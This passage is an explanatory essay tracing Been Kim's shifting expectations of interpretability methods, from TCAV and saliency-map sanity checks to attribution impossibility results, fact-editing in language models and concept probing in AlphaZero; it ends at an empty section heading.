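# Been Kim's changing view of what interpretability methods can deliver

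## What Kim wanted from interpretability in 2018, and the concept test she built

Interpretability researchers try to make the behaviour or inner workings of trained AI models understandable to people. Been Kim finished a doctorate at MIT in 2015 with a thesis on interpretable models for collaboration between people and machines. By 2018 she was at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, and she is now a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to her web page. In 2018 she and her colleagues published Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method for testing whether an idea a person can name, such as stripes, affects what a model predicts. Her view of what such methods can deliver has changed since then.

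### Networks, activations and gradients

A neural network is a calculation that runs in stages called layers. In an image classifier, the first layer takes a list of pixel values, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. It passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. Together they form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per activation. The last layer gives a score for each class, such as "zebra" or "cab", and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs match labelled examples. Because nobody picks the weights by hand, it isn't known in advance what a particular activation stands for.

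The gradient of the zebra score is a list of rates of change, one for each number that feeds into the score. Each rate is how fast the score rises or falls when that number increases by a tiny amount.

Many feature attribution methods apply gradients to the input. They give each pixel a number meant to show how much it mattered to the output, and a saliency map draws those numbers as a picture in which important pixels stand out. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the TCAV paper, which they presented at a conference in 2018, had two complaints about such maps. A map covers a single picture, so someone who wants to know about zebras in general has to look through many maps and judge by eye. The user also has no control over which ideas a map picks up. If a cat's ears are brighter in one map than in another, that does not tell anyone how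 much ears matter to the class "cat". (Kim was also co-writing tests that several saliency methods failed.)

### Enough understanding to use the tool safely

Kim described her aims in a January 2019 interview with Quanta Magazine, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*. She divided the field into two branches. In interpretability for science, researchers run experiments on a network to learn in detail how it behaves. In interpretability for responsible AI, people need only understand a model "just enough to safely use the tool". She had mostly worked on the second.

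Kim used the analogy of a chainsaw. Someone cutting down a tree may have no idea how a chainsaw works, but the manual lists what to be careful of. Kim said she would much rather use the chainsaw with its manual than a handsaw, which is easier to understand but would take her five hours. She was willing to give up full understanding, but her analogy assumes that somebody knows the hazards well enough to write the manual, which is the hard part with a neural network.

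Kim gave the example of a doctor who notices that a cancer model gives positive predictions for many images with a bluish artifact. The doctor can use TCAV to test the concept "blue", and a high score means they have "just identified a problem" in the model. Kim did not want to call this building trust. She said that people are easily fooled into trusting things, and that the point of interpretability is to tell them when a system is not safe to use.

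Kim thought that without interpretability, people "might just drop" AI. Her precedent was expert systems, 1980s programs that looked cheaper than human operators for certain tasks but that, she said, nobody uses now.

Two other remarks by Kim explain the design of TCAV. When the interviewer asked why researchers do not build understandable models from the start, she answered that models were already in use everywhere, including at Google, and suggested that replacing them would be hard. TCAV therefore had to work on finished models. Her group was also working on software to find concepts automatically, but she thought that "enabling the conversation between machines and humans" was the crux of interpretability. In 2019 this conversation was rather one-sided, with experts bringing hypotheses and testing them on the model. Kim described an eye doctor who was excited about TCAV because she already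 had many hypotheses about what a model might be doing.

### How TCAV works

Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes affect a network's zebra score. The user collects pictures of striped things, which need not come from the network's training data. A few dozen can be enough. The user also collects random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer.

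A linear classifier then learns to separate the two clouds of points. In two dimensions the boundary would be a straight line, and in a layer with thousands of units it is the flat equivalent. The concept activation vector, v, is the arrow of length 1 at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. Moving a picture's activations along v makes them more like the activations of striped things.

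So far this shows only that the layer carries information about stripes. The next step asks whether the zebra score responds to it. TCAV takes real zebra pictures and computes for each one the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activations move a tiny step along v. If h is the part of the network that turns this layer's activations into the zebra score, then

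S = ∇h · v

where ∇h is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

If a layer has only two units, with v = (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for one zebra picture is (1, −0.5), then S = 1 × 0.6 + (−0.5) × 0.8 = 0.2. S is positive, so a nudge towards stripes raises the zebra score for this picture. The user repeats the calculation for every zebra picture, and the TCAV score is the share of pictures with a positive S. If four out of five pictures have a positive S, the score is 0.8.

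The score is the share of pictures with a positive S, regardless of how large S is. Four pictures at S = 0.2 and one at −0.1 give 0.8, and so do four pictures at 0.0001 and one at −50. Kim and her co-authors wrote that one could also use a measure that takes magnitude into account. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021), which Kim co-wrote, explains that they counted signs because the scale of S isn't known beforehand. In the Quanta Magazine interview, however, Kim herself described the score as how much the probability of a prediction increases, which sounds like a measure of size.

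The last step guards against chance results. Any two sets of pictures yield a boundary, and therefore a vector, even if the "concept" set is random. Kim and colleagues retrained each vector many times, typically 500, against fresh random batches, and rejected concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from 0.5. Schrouff and colleagues point out in a footnote that the published code instead compares the concept's scores with those of vectors trained on random pictures. At one layer, this step rejected a "dotted" vector that had scored high for zebras.

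### The tests in the 2018 paper

The TCAV team first tried the method on two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although the training labels did not include gender. These results are believable, but they could not show that TCAV was right because nobody knew independently what the two networks relied on.

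To test TCAV, the team built a case where they roughly knew the answer. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each one. In one version of the data, every caption was correct. In the others, they replaced some captions with random words, so a cab might carry the word "rabbit". They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions, and then tested them on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption at every noise level, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions got noisier, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. The experiment is small, and its "ground truth" is inferred from accuracy, but it could have shown that TCAV was wrong.

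The same networks were also used to test saliency maps on people. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw maps from two of the networks, one with entirely correct captions and one with entirely random ones. The maps came from two methods, including SmoothGrad, which Kim had co-developed a year earlier. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of object class and map type. In each task, they saw four images with their maps, rated from 1 to 10 how important the picture and the caption were to the model, and said how confident they were. Workers correctly identified which was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

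This is good evidence against those maps in that setting, but weaker evidence about TCAV. In a later review chapter, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) write that people almost always chose correctly when they saw TCAV scores, but the original paper describes no such group. Its workers saw saliency maps, and it did not test how well people read TCAV scores.

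The medical case concerned diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. A model graded photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use for that grade and a low score to an irrelevant one. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. This fitted the model's known error of often grading mild cases as moderate. The one expert the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to put less weight on those aneurysms.

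TCAV gave her no way of doing that. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, again including Kim, built models that first predict named concepts, such as a bone spur in a knee x-ray, and then compute the diagnosis from those predictions alone. A radiologist can therefore correct a wrong concept and see how the diagnosis changes. This requires training a new model on data with concept labels, an approach Kim had dismissed in 2019. On bird photographs, linear classifiers reading the activations of an ordinary network got about 9% of the concepts wrong, against about 3% for the bottleneck models. This result is a warning for TCAV, because an ordinary network may not represent the user's concept in a form that a straight boundary can pick out.

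### Limits, and the replies to them

TCAV tests only the concepts a user thinks of testing. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), by Ghorbani and colleagues including Zou and Kim, addressed this with software that cuts the pictures of a class into pieces, groups pieces with similar activations and runs TCAV on each group. For basketball, the software discovered, without anyone having to guess it first, that the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of the 50 training pictures the team inspected, 48 had a jersey in them. But people still have to recognise what the pieces in a group have in common, and Kim later said that TCAV cannot reach concepts that humans have no name for.

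A high score also does not show that the concept is the main one. Yeh and colleagues describe a "completeness" score for a whole set of concepts, which measures how much of the model's accuracy above chance one can recover from the concepts alone, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. Their example is a model that outputs whether an odd number of its yes-or-no inputs are "yes". Completeness is 1 when every input is included as a concept, but it drops to 0 if even one is left out. Changing the missing input always flips the answer, so predicting it from the remaining inputs is no better than guessing.

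The choice of layer also affects the test's result. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues trained a network on artificial pictures of coloured and textured shapes. For one class, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at another, although linear classifiers could detect shapes well at both. In a standard photo classifier, outright contradictions were uncommon, but the layers disagreed substantially for 14% of concept-class combinations. The researchers suspect that vectors from different layers capture different aspects of a concept. They do not think people should stop using concept vectors, but they advise testing several layers and checking whether the vectors of related concepts overlap.

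The choice of random pictures is another source of trouble. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that a user may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, so that a concept appears to matter in the first run but not in the second. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often stops shrinking as N grows, because the score counts only the signs of S. If S is close to zero for some zebra pictures, a tiny change in v flips its sign, however many random pictures were used. Like the original paper, they recommend averaging over several runs, and they show that the variance then falls in inverse proportion to the number of runs.

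*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, so that an S near zero counts as about a half. At a steepness setting of α = 1, the S of 0.2 in the zebra example counts as 0.58 instead of 1. As α grows, the score approaches the original TCAV score. Under the paper's statistical assumptions, one vector trained on all the examples then gives a score that varies no more than the average over several vectors. This does not really contradict Wenkmann and Garreau, whose advice is for people who keep the original count.

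Correlated concepts are the most damaging problem, since averaging does not help. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019), which Kim also co-authored, Goyal, Feder and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In their data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network learned to ignore colour. When the team recoloured a bar and changed nothing else, the prediction stayed the same. TCAV nevertheless gave colour a score of 1.0. Their alternative, the causal concept effect, is the average change in the model's output when one adds or removes the concept and keeps everything else fixed. This is easy to measure with coloured bars, but photographs require a second model to generate the altered pictures, and that model can learn the same correlations.

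With colour and orientation balanced, Goyal's team found that TCAV correctly scored colour at zero. Schrouff and colleagues used similar bars, with colour unrelated to the label and a network that made no errors on the test pictures, but colour still came out as significant at two of three layers. The values of S were smaller for colour than for orientation, but TCAV ignores that difference because it counts only their signs. One of the paper's headings reads "TCAV alone overestimates concept importance", and Schrouff and colleagues propose a replacement that averages the sizes of S.

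The newest assessment, *ICON decomposition* (2026), extends this to medical images. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs, then tested it on pictures to which they had added a microscope-lens artifact, mostly alongside melanoma. The classifier had never seen the artifact in training, so it could not have learned to rely on it, but concept-vector scores still gave the artifact a substantial share of the importance. For a timestamp that was also absent from the training data, the share from Kim's original type of vector ranged from 0.5% to 11% across sets of test pictures. The team attributes these errors to testing each concept separately, which can credit a concept with the importance of others that occur with it. Their method divides a layer's variation among all the concepts at once, and it gave both artifacts less than 1% in the final layers. However,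 it measures what a layer's activations vary with, whereas TCAV measures how the output responds when those activations are changed slightly.

For Kim's doctor with the bluish images, a high score for "blue" is therefore a reason to look further but does not establish a problem. The colour may just occur alongside the disease in the pictures the doctor used for the test. To find out whether the model depends on the colour, the doctor would have to change the tint and run the model again.

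## How popular explanation methods failed basic tests

In 2017 Kim co-wrote a paper that introduced a saliency method and another that criticised such methods. The new method, SmoothGrad, makes gradient maps less speckled by adding random noise to many copies of a picture and averaging their maps. The critical paper was *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. Kim's web page says of these methods that, with a constant shift in the input, "we can make them show whatever we want". For example, suppose someone adds 10 to every pixel value and adjusts the network's first layer to subtract it again. The predictions stay the same, but a method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value draws a different map.

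Kim's team found a more basic problem by accident. Kim (2023), in *Model Interpretability & Editing*, a guest lecture at Stanford, recalled that in 2018 they were trying to write a different paper when they noticed that a trained and an untrained network gave indistinguishable saliency maps. "We thought we had a bug, but it turned out we didn't," she said. An untrained network has random weights, so its predictions are guesses. If its map for a picture of a bird matches the trained network's map, the map cannot show what the trained network learned about birds from training.

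### Two tests with random networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues first reported the problem in a short 2018 workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. Later that year, their *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* developed the finding into two tests that anyone can run on a saliency method.

In one test, the researchers computed a map for a picture, replaced the weights of the network's last layer with random numbers, and computed the map again. They kept randomising earlier layers, one step at a time, until no learned weights were left, which took 17 steps for Inception V3. If a method reflects what the network has learned, its map should change a great deal as more layers are randomised.

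In the other test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new network of the same design until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training pictures. It could do this only by memorising them, and on new pictures it did no better than chance. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. In their medical example, if someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanation does not change, it never explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

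The team compared the maps both by eye and with numerical measures. Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by importance and compares the two rankings, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The team calculated it with and without the signs that separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, and another measure compares the directions of their edges.

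| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the rate of change of the class score for each pixel | Passed |
| SmoothGrad | Averages the maps of noisy copies | Changed substantially with shuffled labels |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients, which gives a coarse map | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Computes the gradient but drops negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
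| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps | Failed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages the gradient as the picture fades in from a baseline, such as black, and multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline | Mixed |

The Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers the team randomised. With Integrated Gradients, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird remained visible after several more steps. Someone judging by eye could easily mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a real explanation.

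Part of the reason is that some methods multiply the gradient by the picture, so the picture stays visible even when the gradient is noise. The team also analysed a tiny network with a single filter and found that it picks out edges whatever the filter's weights are. Pixels in a uniform area all have the same surroundings and therefore the same gradient, while pixels at an edge get a different one. Maps from the failing methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

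Kim summarizes the paper on her web page by writing that saliency maps "have little to do with the model's prediction!" and that some maps from trained and random networks look the same. The second claim matches the paper, but the first is too broad, because plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Kim and her coauthors also end the paper by calling the work a stepping stone "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Still, passing shows only that a map depends on the network, not that people can read the map correctly.

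### Objections to the tests

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the developers of Integrated Gradients, had already objected to the workshop paper in *A Note about* (2018). They looked at its results on handwritten digits, where nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all of these pixels a score of zero, whatever the network. Two maps that share so many zeros correlate strongly even if everything else in them is random. The workshop paper had also dropped the signs of the scores. When Sundararajan and Taly kept them, the correlation fell to 0 as they randomised the network. They agreed, however, that people look at the pictures and not the numbers, and that the pictures needed more work. In a note added to the workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues replied that *Sanity Checks* addresses these concerns. *Sanity Checks* does report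 both signed and unsigned correlations, which is why its results for Integrated Gradients are mixed.

Another objection is that a trained network and a random one may produce similar maps because of the picture, not because the method is faulty. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing there, so both networks' maps may highlight it, and both may be correct. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) designed tasks in which the right map for a trained network should differ from a random network's. One task placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this test: the trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the random network's map covered both pictures. The evidence consists of example maps rather than similarity scores, but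 it does show that the method's output depends at least partly on the model. With an ordinary photo classifier, though, the map may still look the same after the weights are randomized. Yona and Greenfeld do not dispute that an explanation should depend on the model, but they think this requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues at Facebook AI found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) that the results do not carry over directly to text either. They also confirmed that multiplying by the input adds the input's structure to the saliency map.

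The most damaging criticism concerns using the tests to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that pure noise gets a nearly ideal SSIM score, because two unrelated noisy maps never resemble each other. Gradient maps are noisy, so part of their success may have nothing to do with the model. Randomising from the top down also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the flat surface of a lake, for example, the lake remains irrelevant whatever happens above them, and a good explanation should still leave it out. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, so randomising that layer may barely alter the output.

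Binder's team compared the weight test with one in which they blurred the regions a map marked as most important and measured how far the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation did much better than plain gradients on this test, the reverse of the 2018 order. So did layer-wise relevance propagation, which several members of the team had helped to invent. They acknowledge that blurring produces pictures unlike any the network has seen, which is a problem for their own test. They conclude that randomisation can be used as a yes-or-no check but not to choose between methods that pass it.

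In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the weight test. Two of them had worked on the Binder paper. In one version of the test, they averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture and randomised the network from the bottom up. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only a little, from about 0.50 to 0.46 on one network and from 0.38 to 0.34 on another. A second version measures how much more disordered a map becomes when the whole network is random, and it ranked Guided Backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so they count all the methods as passing the yes-or-no check, including the one that failed in 2018. Neither the 2018 paper nor this one sets a threshold for how much a map must change, which explains part of the disagreement.

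Researchers still run the tests in 2026, but more cautiously. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes them as necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the Binder paper's objections but still uses the weight test as one diagnostic among others. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the result depends on the similarity measure. After full randomisation, one kind of map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests it failed, but the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. In *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of Earth-system models, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input both did well, although both had given mixed results on images.

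The yes-or-no check still holds despite these criticisms, because a map that stays the same when the network's weights are randomized is no use for debugging the network. But how much the map changes is a poor guide to which method to trust.

### What an attribution cannot tell its reader

A map can mislead even if it depends on the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), which Kim co-wrote with Bilodeau, Jaques and others, studied what happens when people use attributions to predict how a model would respond to a change. A loan applicant, for instance, may want to know whether a higher credit score would raise the predicted chance of approval.

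Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output on a baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, another popular method, which averages what a feature adds to the output across different combinations of the other features.

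An attribution that satisfies completeness accounts for the difference in output between the baseline and the input, but it may not describe how the output changes near the input. For example, a model with one feature, f(x) = 2x − x², outputs 0 at a baseline of x = 0 and 3 − 2.25 = 0.75 at x = 1.5. Completeness assigns the whole difference, +0.75, to the only feature, so a reader would naturally conclude that raising x raises the output. But the slope of f is 2 − 2x, which is −1 at x = 1.5, and at x = 1.6 the output has dropped to 0.64.

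Another model, g(x) = x/2, also has an attribution of +0.75 at x = 1.5, but its output rises with x. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell the two models apart. If they answer "falling" with probability τ when they see +0.75, they are right about f with probability τ and right about g with probability 1 − τ. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would with random guessing.

The theorem generalises this. The user picks two hypotheses about how the output behaves near x as one feature changes, and decides between them from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the worst-case model. For any complete and linear method,

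specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

whereas a perfect test would score 2. The proof shows that for any behaviour near x and any attribution value, some model in the class has both.

For this to hold, the feature must be able to vary around x, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image normally does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to behave one way near x and another way further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

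A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image data sets. They checked how well each method could be used to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The image result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test treated single pixels as features, whereas people usually read a saliency map by region.

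Their advice is to define the task and then query the model directly. To check whether a feature matters, one changes it at random n times and looks for a change in the output. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, δ is the size of the change to the feature and ε is the smallest change in output that matters, such a test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

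1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect the effect of a single feature 92% of the time. Detecting the effect of ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, over 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 queries, according to the paper. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this brute-force approach works in principle for whole images but is not very practical.

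Kim again goes further on her web page than the paper does, writing that an attribution "doesn't mean you can conclude anything about the actual model's behavior". The theorem rules out less than that. Plain gradients, which are not complete, reliably show the effect of a small enough change. A complete attribution can still account for a difference from the baseline, which is the purpose of completeness. Attributions may also be informative if the user knows more about the model or how it was trained. The theorem does not apply to TCAV, which does not divide an output among input features. But it does undercut a common use of attributions. Bilodeau's team cite a study of clinical trials that took attributions near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, an inference that is not guaranteed to be better than a guess.

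Other impossibility results start from different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions, and it proposes scoring groups of features instead. It criticises Bilodeau's team for offering no way forward, though they had argued for direct queries. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable, but the ranking then no longer separates features within a correlated group.

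### Unknown flaws and misplaced facts

Kim worked on two more studies with discouraging results. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), she and Adebayo's team tested whether explanations reveal that a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a mark that happens to appear in many pictures of one class. Kim concludes that existing methods can test for a flaw the user already suspects, but that many of them don't help with one the user hasn't thought of. This weakens the hope that explanations will warn people when a model is unsafe, since people most need warnings about flaws they don't suspect.

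*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase, Bansal, Kim and Ghandeharioun, concerns language models. Kim told her Stanford audience that the project began as an attempt to find where a model stores ethical knowledge and edit it there. The team started from ROME, an existing method for changing a fact in a language model, and the tracing procedure its developers used to locate facts. The procedure runs the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and saves its activations. It then adds noise to the subject, "Space Needle", so that the model no longer answers "Seattle", and restores the saved activations one place at a time. If restoring the activations in one place brings the answer back, the fact is supposedly stored there.

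Before looking for ethics in a model, the team checked whether edits work better where tracing locates the fact, and found that they do not. ROME usually edited layer 6, but for many facts the tracing effect peaked in another layer, and at layer 6 its correlation with editing success was, if anything, slightly negative. The team also tried other definitions of an edit and four editing methods, including fine-tuning (further training). In each case, the choice of layer mattered far more than the tracing result. Edits can still succeed, but a successful edit is no evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer, and locating a fact in a layer is a poor reason to edit there.

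### Narrower expectations

Kim introduced these results to the students as the part of the talk where "we move backwards". An audience member said that dozens or perhaps hundreds of people had used such methods, and asked whether most of that work was invalid. Kim began by saying that her results show the methods to be random, and mentioned 50% of the papers "in the optimistic case", apparently meaning that half might be right by luck. The theorem limits what anyone can guarantee from an attribution alone, so it does not support this or any other estimate of how many published conclusions are true.

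Kim was more careful in the rest of her answer. An explanation might make doctors more efficient or help engineers find bugs, and she was willing to accept that noisy tools and people can work well together if researchers had tested that benefit properly, with the right controls. She said "we need to narrow down our expectations," but she was not telling the students to abandon the methods.

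## Learning new chess ideas from AlphaZero

In 2019 Kim mostly worked on giving people just enough understanding to use a model safely. In the abstract of *Beyond interpretability*, her 2022 keynote at ICLR (a large machine learning conference), she argued that researchers should also "study AI machines as scientific objects", both in isolation and with people. Her ultimate goal was a language that would let people "learn from and be inspired by AI". She expected it to be imperfect but useful, like any language.

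At the end of that year she gave her reasons in an essay titled *Been Kim* for the education company DeepLearning.AI. She wrote that researchers had built explanation tools through trial and error and intuition about what people would find helpful, and that many of the tools behaved in unexpected ways. Drug developers also rely on trial and error, she wrote, but they have biology and genetics to guide them. One example she gave of the science she wanted was a University of Tübingen finding that neural networks respond to texture more than to shape. Someone who knows this will be careful with a saliency map that seems to trace an elephant's outline, because the network may be responding to the texture of the elephant's skin. Kim did not want engineers to stop building tools in the meantime.

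In her 2023 Stanford lecture, Kim described an experiment in which software agents made soup together in a simple video game. Each agent was a concept bottleneck model, with concepts such as its partner's position and orientation. When the researchers interfered with an agent's estimates of these concepts in a kitchen where the agents had to cooperate, the rewards fell sharply, and they fell most when the estimate was of the partner's orientation. This puzzled Kim until she realised that an agent facing the pot is probably about to go to it, so orientation helps predict an agent's next move.

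### Move 37 and the claim about safety

Kim's main example of something worth learning from a machine was a move in Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was so odd that an expert commentator went quiet and then called it very strange. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. Kim showed the students two overlapping circles, one for what people can represent and one for what machines can, and placed move 37 in the machine-only part. She wanted people to expand their circle by learning new concepts from machines. She warned the students, though, that by the end of the lecture they still wouldn't know how AlphaGo had found the move.

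TCAV can't help here, because nobody can supply examples of an idea that people don't yet have. When an audience member suggested having machines translate their representations into human language, Kim replied that TCAV had been an attempt at something similar, but that people have no words for something like move 37. Relying only on human words would miss a lot of valuable knowledge.

She also told the students that solving this problem is "in a way" a "superset of solving AI safety". She expected a shared vocabulary to help people build machines that fit their values and goals. If people could ask a model about everything it represents, including its aims, and check the answers, they would indeed have much of what they need to judge its safety.

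Kim's chess project had a much lower bar. She said that if AlphaZero had 10,000 superhuman concepts and the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could digest only three of them, that would be a big win. Someone assessing safety, though, would also have to worry about the other 9,997. People can also learn a lot from a model that has serious weaknesses. One audience member brought up amateur Go players who had recently exploited a gap in what a strong program had learned. Learning from a model shows that some of its knowledge is useful and can be passed on, but safety depends on everything the model might do. The claim may hold for the complete conversation Kim hoped for, but it does not hold for anything she and her colleagues have built so far.

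### Looking for human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the game's result. A tree search then uses the network to look ahead through moves and replies. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied the network without the search. The team included Kim and Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007.

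They first wanted to know whether the network represents ideas that human players already have. They treated each concept as a small program that takes a position and returns a number. Some of these programs came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores features such as king safety and piece mobility. The team wrote 116 more, including one that checks whether a player still has both bishops.

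The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games, ran them through the network and recorded the activations. For each concept they then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept's value from one layer's activations:

prediction = w · z + b

Here z is the vector of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training keeps the prediction error small but penalises large weights, so most of the weights end up at zero. The score on new positions is

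r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

so 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the team used a similar score based on how often the probe was right.

They repeated this for every layer and for copies of the network saved during a million training steps. The charts therefore show when in training and where in the network each concept becomes readable. The charts also include controls, because layer 0 is the raw board and step 0 is a network with random weights. Several saliency methods had failed because they were not sensitive enough to the difference between a trained network and a random one.

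Probes could barely read many concepts until about 32,000 training steps. After that, their scores rose quickly. The scores climbed through the early layers and typically levelled off around layer 10, where a probe could predict Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75 from 64,000 steps onwards. A threatened checkmate became more readable all the way through the network, which suggests the network looks at least one move ahead even without the search. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard or impossible to read.

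Kramnik's judgement matched the charts. Before seeing the other results, he compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training. He thought the version at 16,000 steps estimated the value of the pieces only crudely, while the version at 32,000 estimated it well. Later versions mainly improved in king safety and in predicting which attacks would succeed.

AlphaZero learned openings in a very different order from humans. In the earliest recorded games, people nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and over the centuries they came to use more first moves. AlphaZero started with all first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Separate training runs also came to prefer different moves. In one well-known opening, one run gave a particular defence a probability of 92.8% and another gave it 5.5%, although experts consider that defence about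 as good as the main alternative.

A successful probe shows that someone can read a concept from the activations, but not that the network uses it. In a longer preprint of the study (2021), McGrath and colleagues explain that a probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the concept. Goyal's team could recolour a bar and change nothing else, but changing one chess concept can change others. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Researchers could alter the activations instead, but this might put the network in a state that never occurs in play, and its output might then be meaningless.

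The team's probes test whether a concept can be read from the network, but unlike TCAV, they don't test whether it affects the output. In one result that illustrates the problem, the team could read Stockfish's measure of material imbalance from the early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs, and the measure contributed almost nothing when they used human concepts to predict the network's evaluation of a position.

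The researchers could not explain most of the patterns they found in later layers with the concepts they had. They ended by asking whether one could "go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new". Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something similar in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. They describe the deeper representations as "alien". That may be right, but accuracy could also fall because the network no longer uses the information or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

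### Finding concepts that people lack

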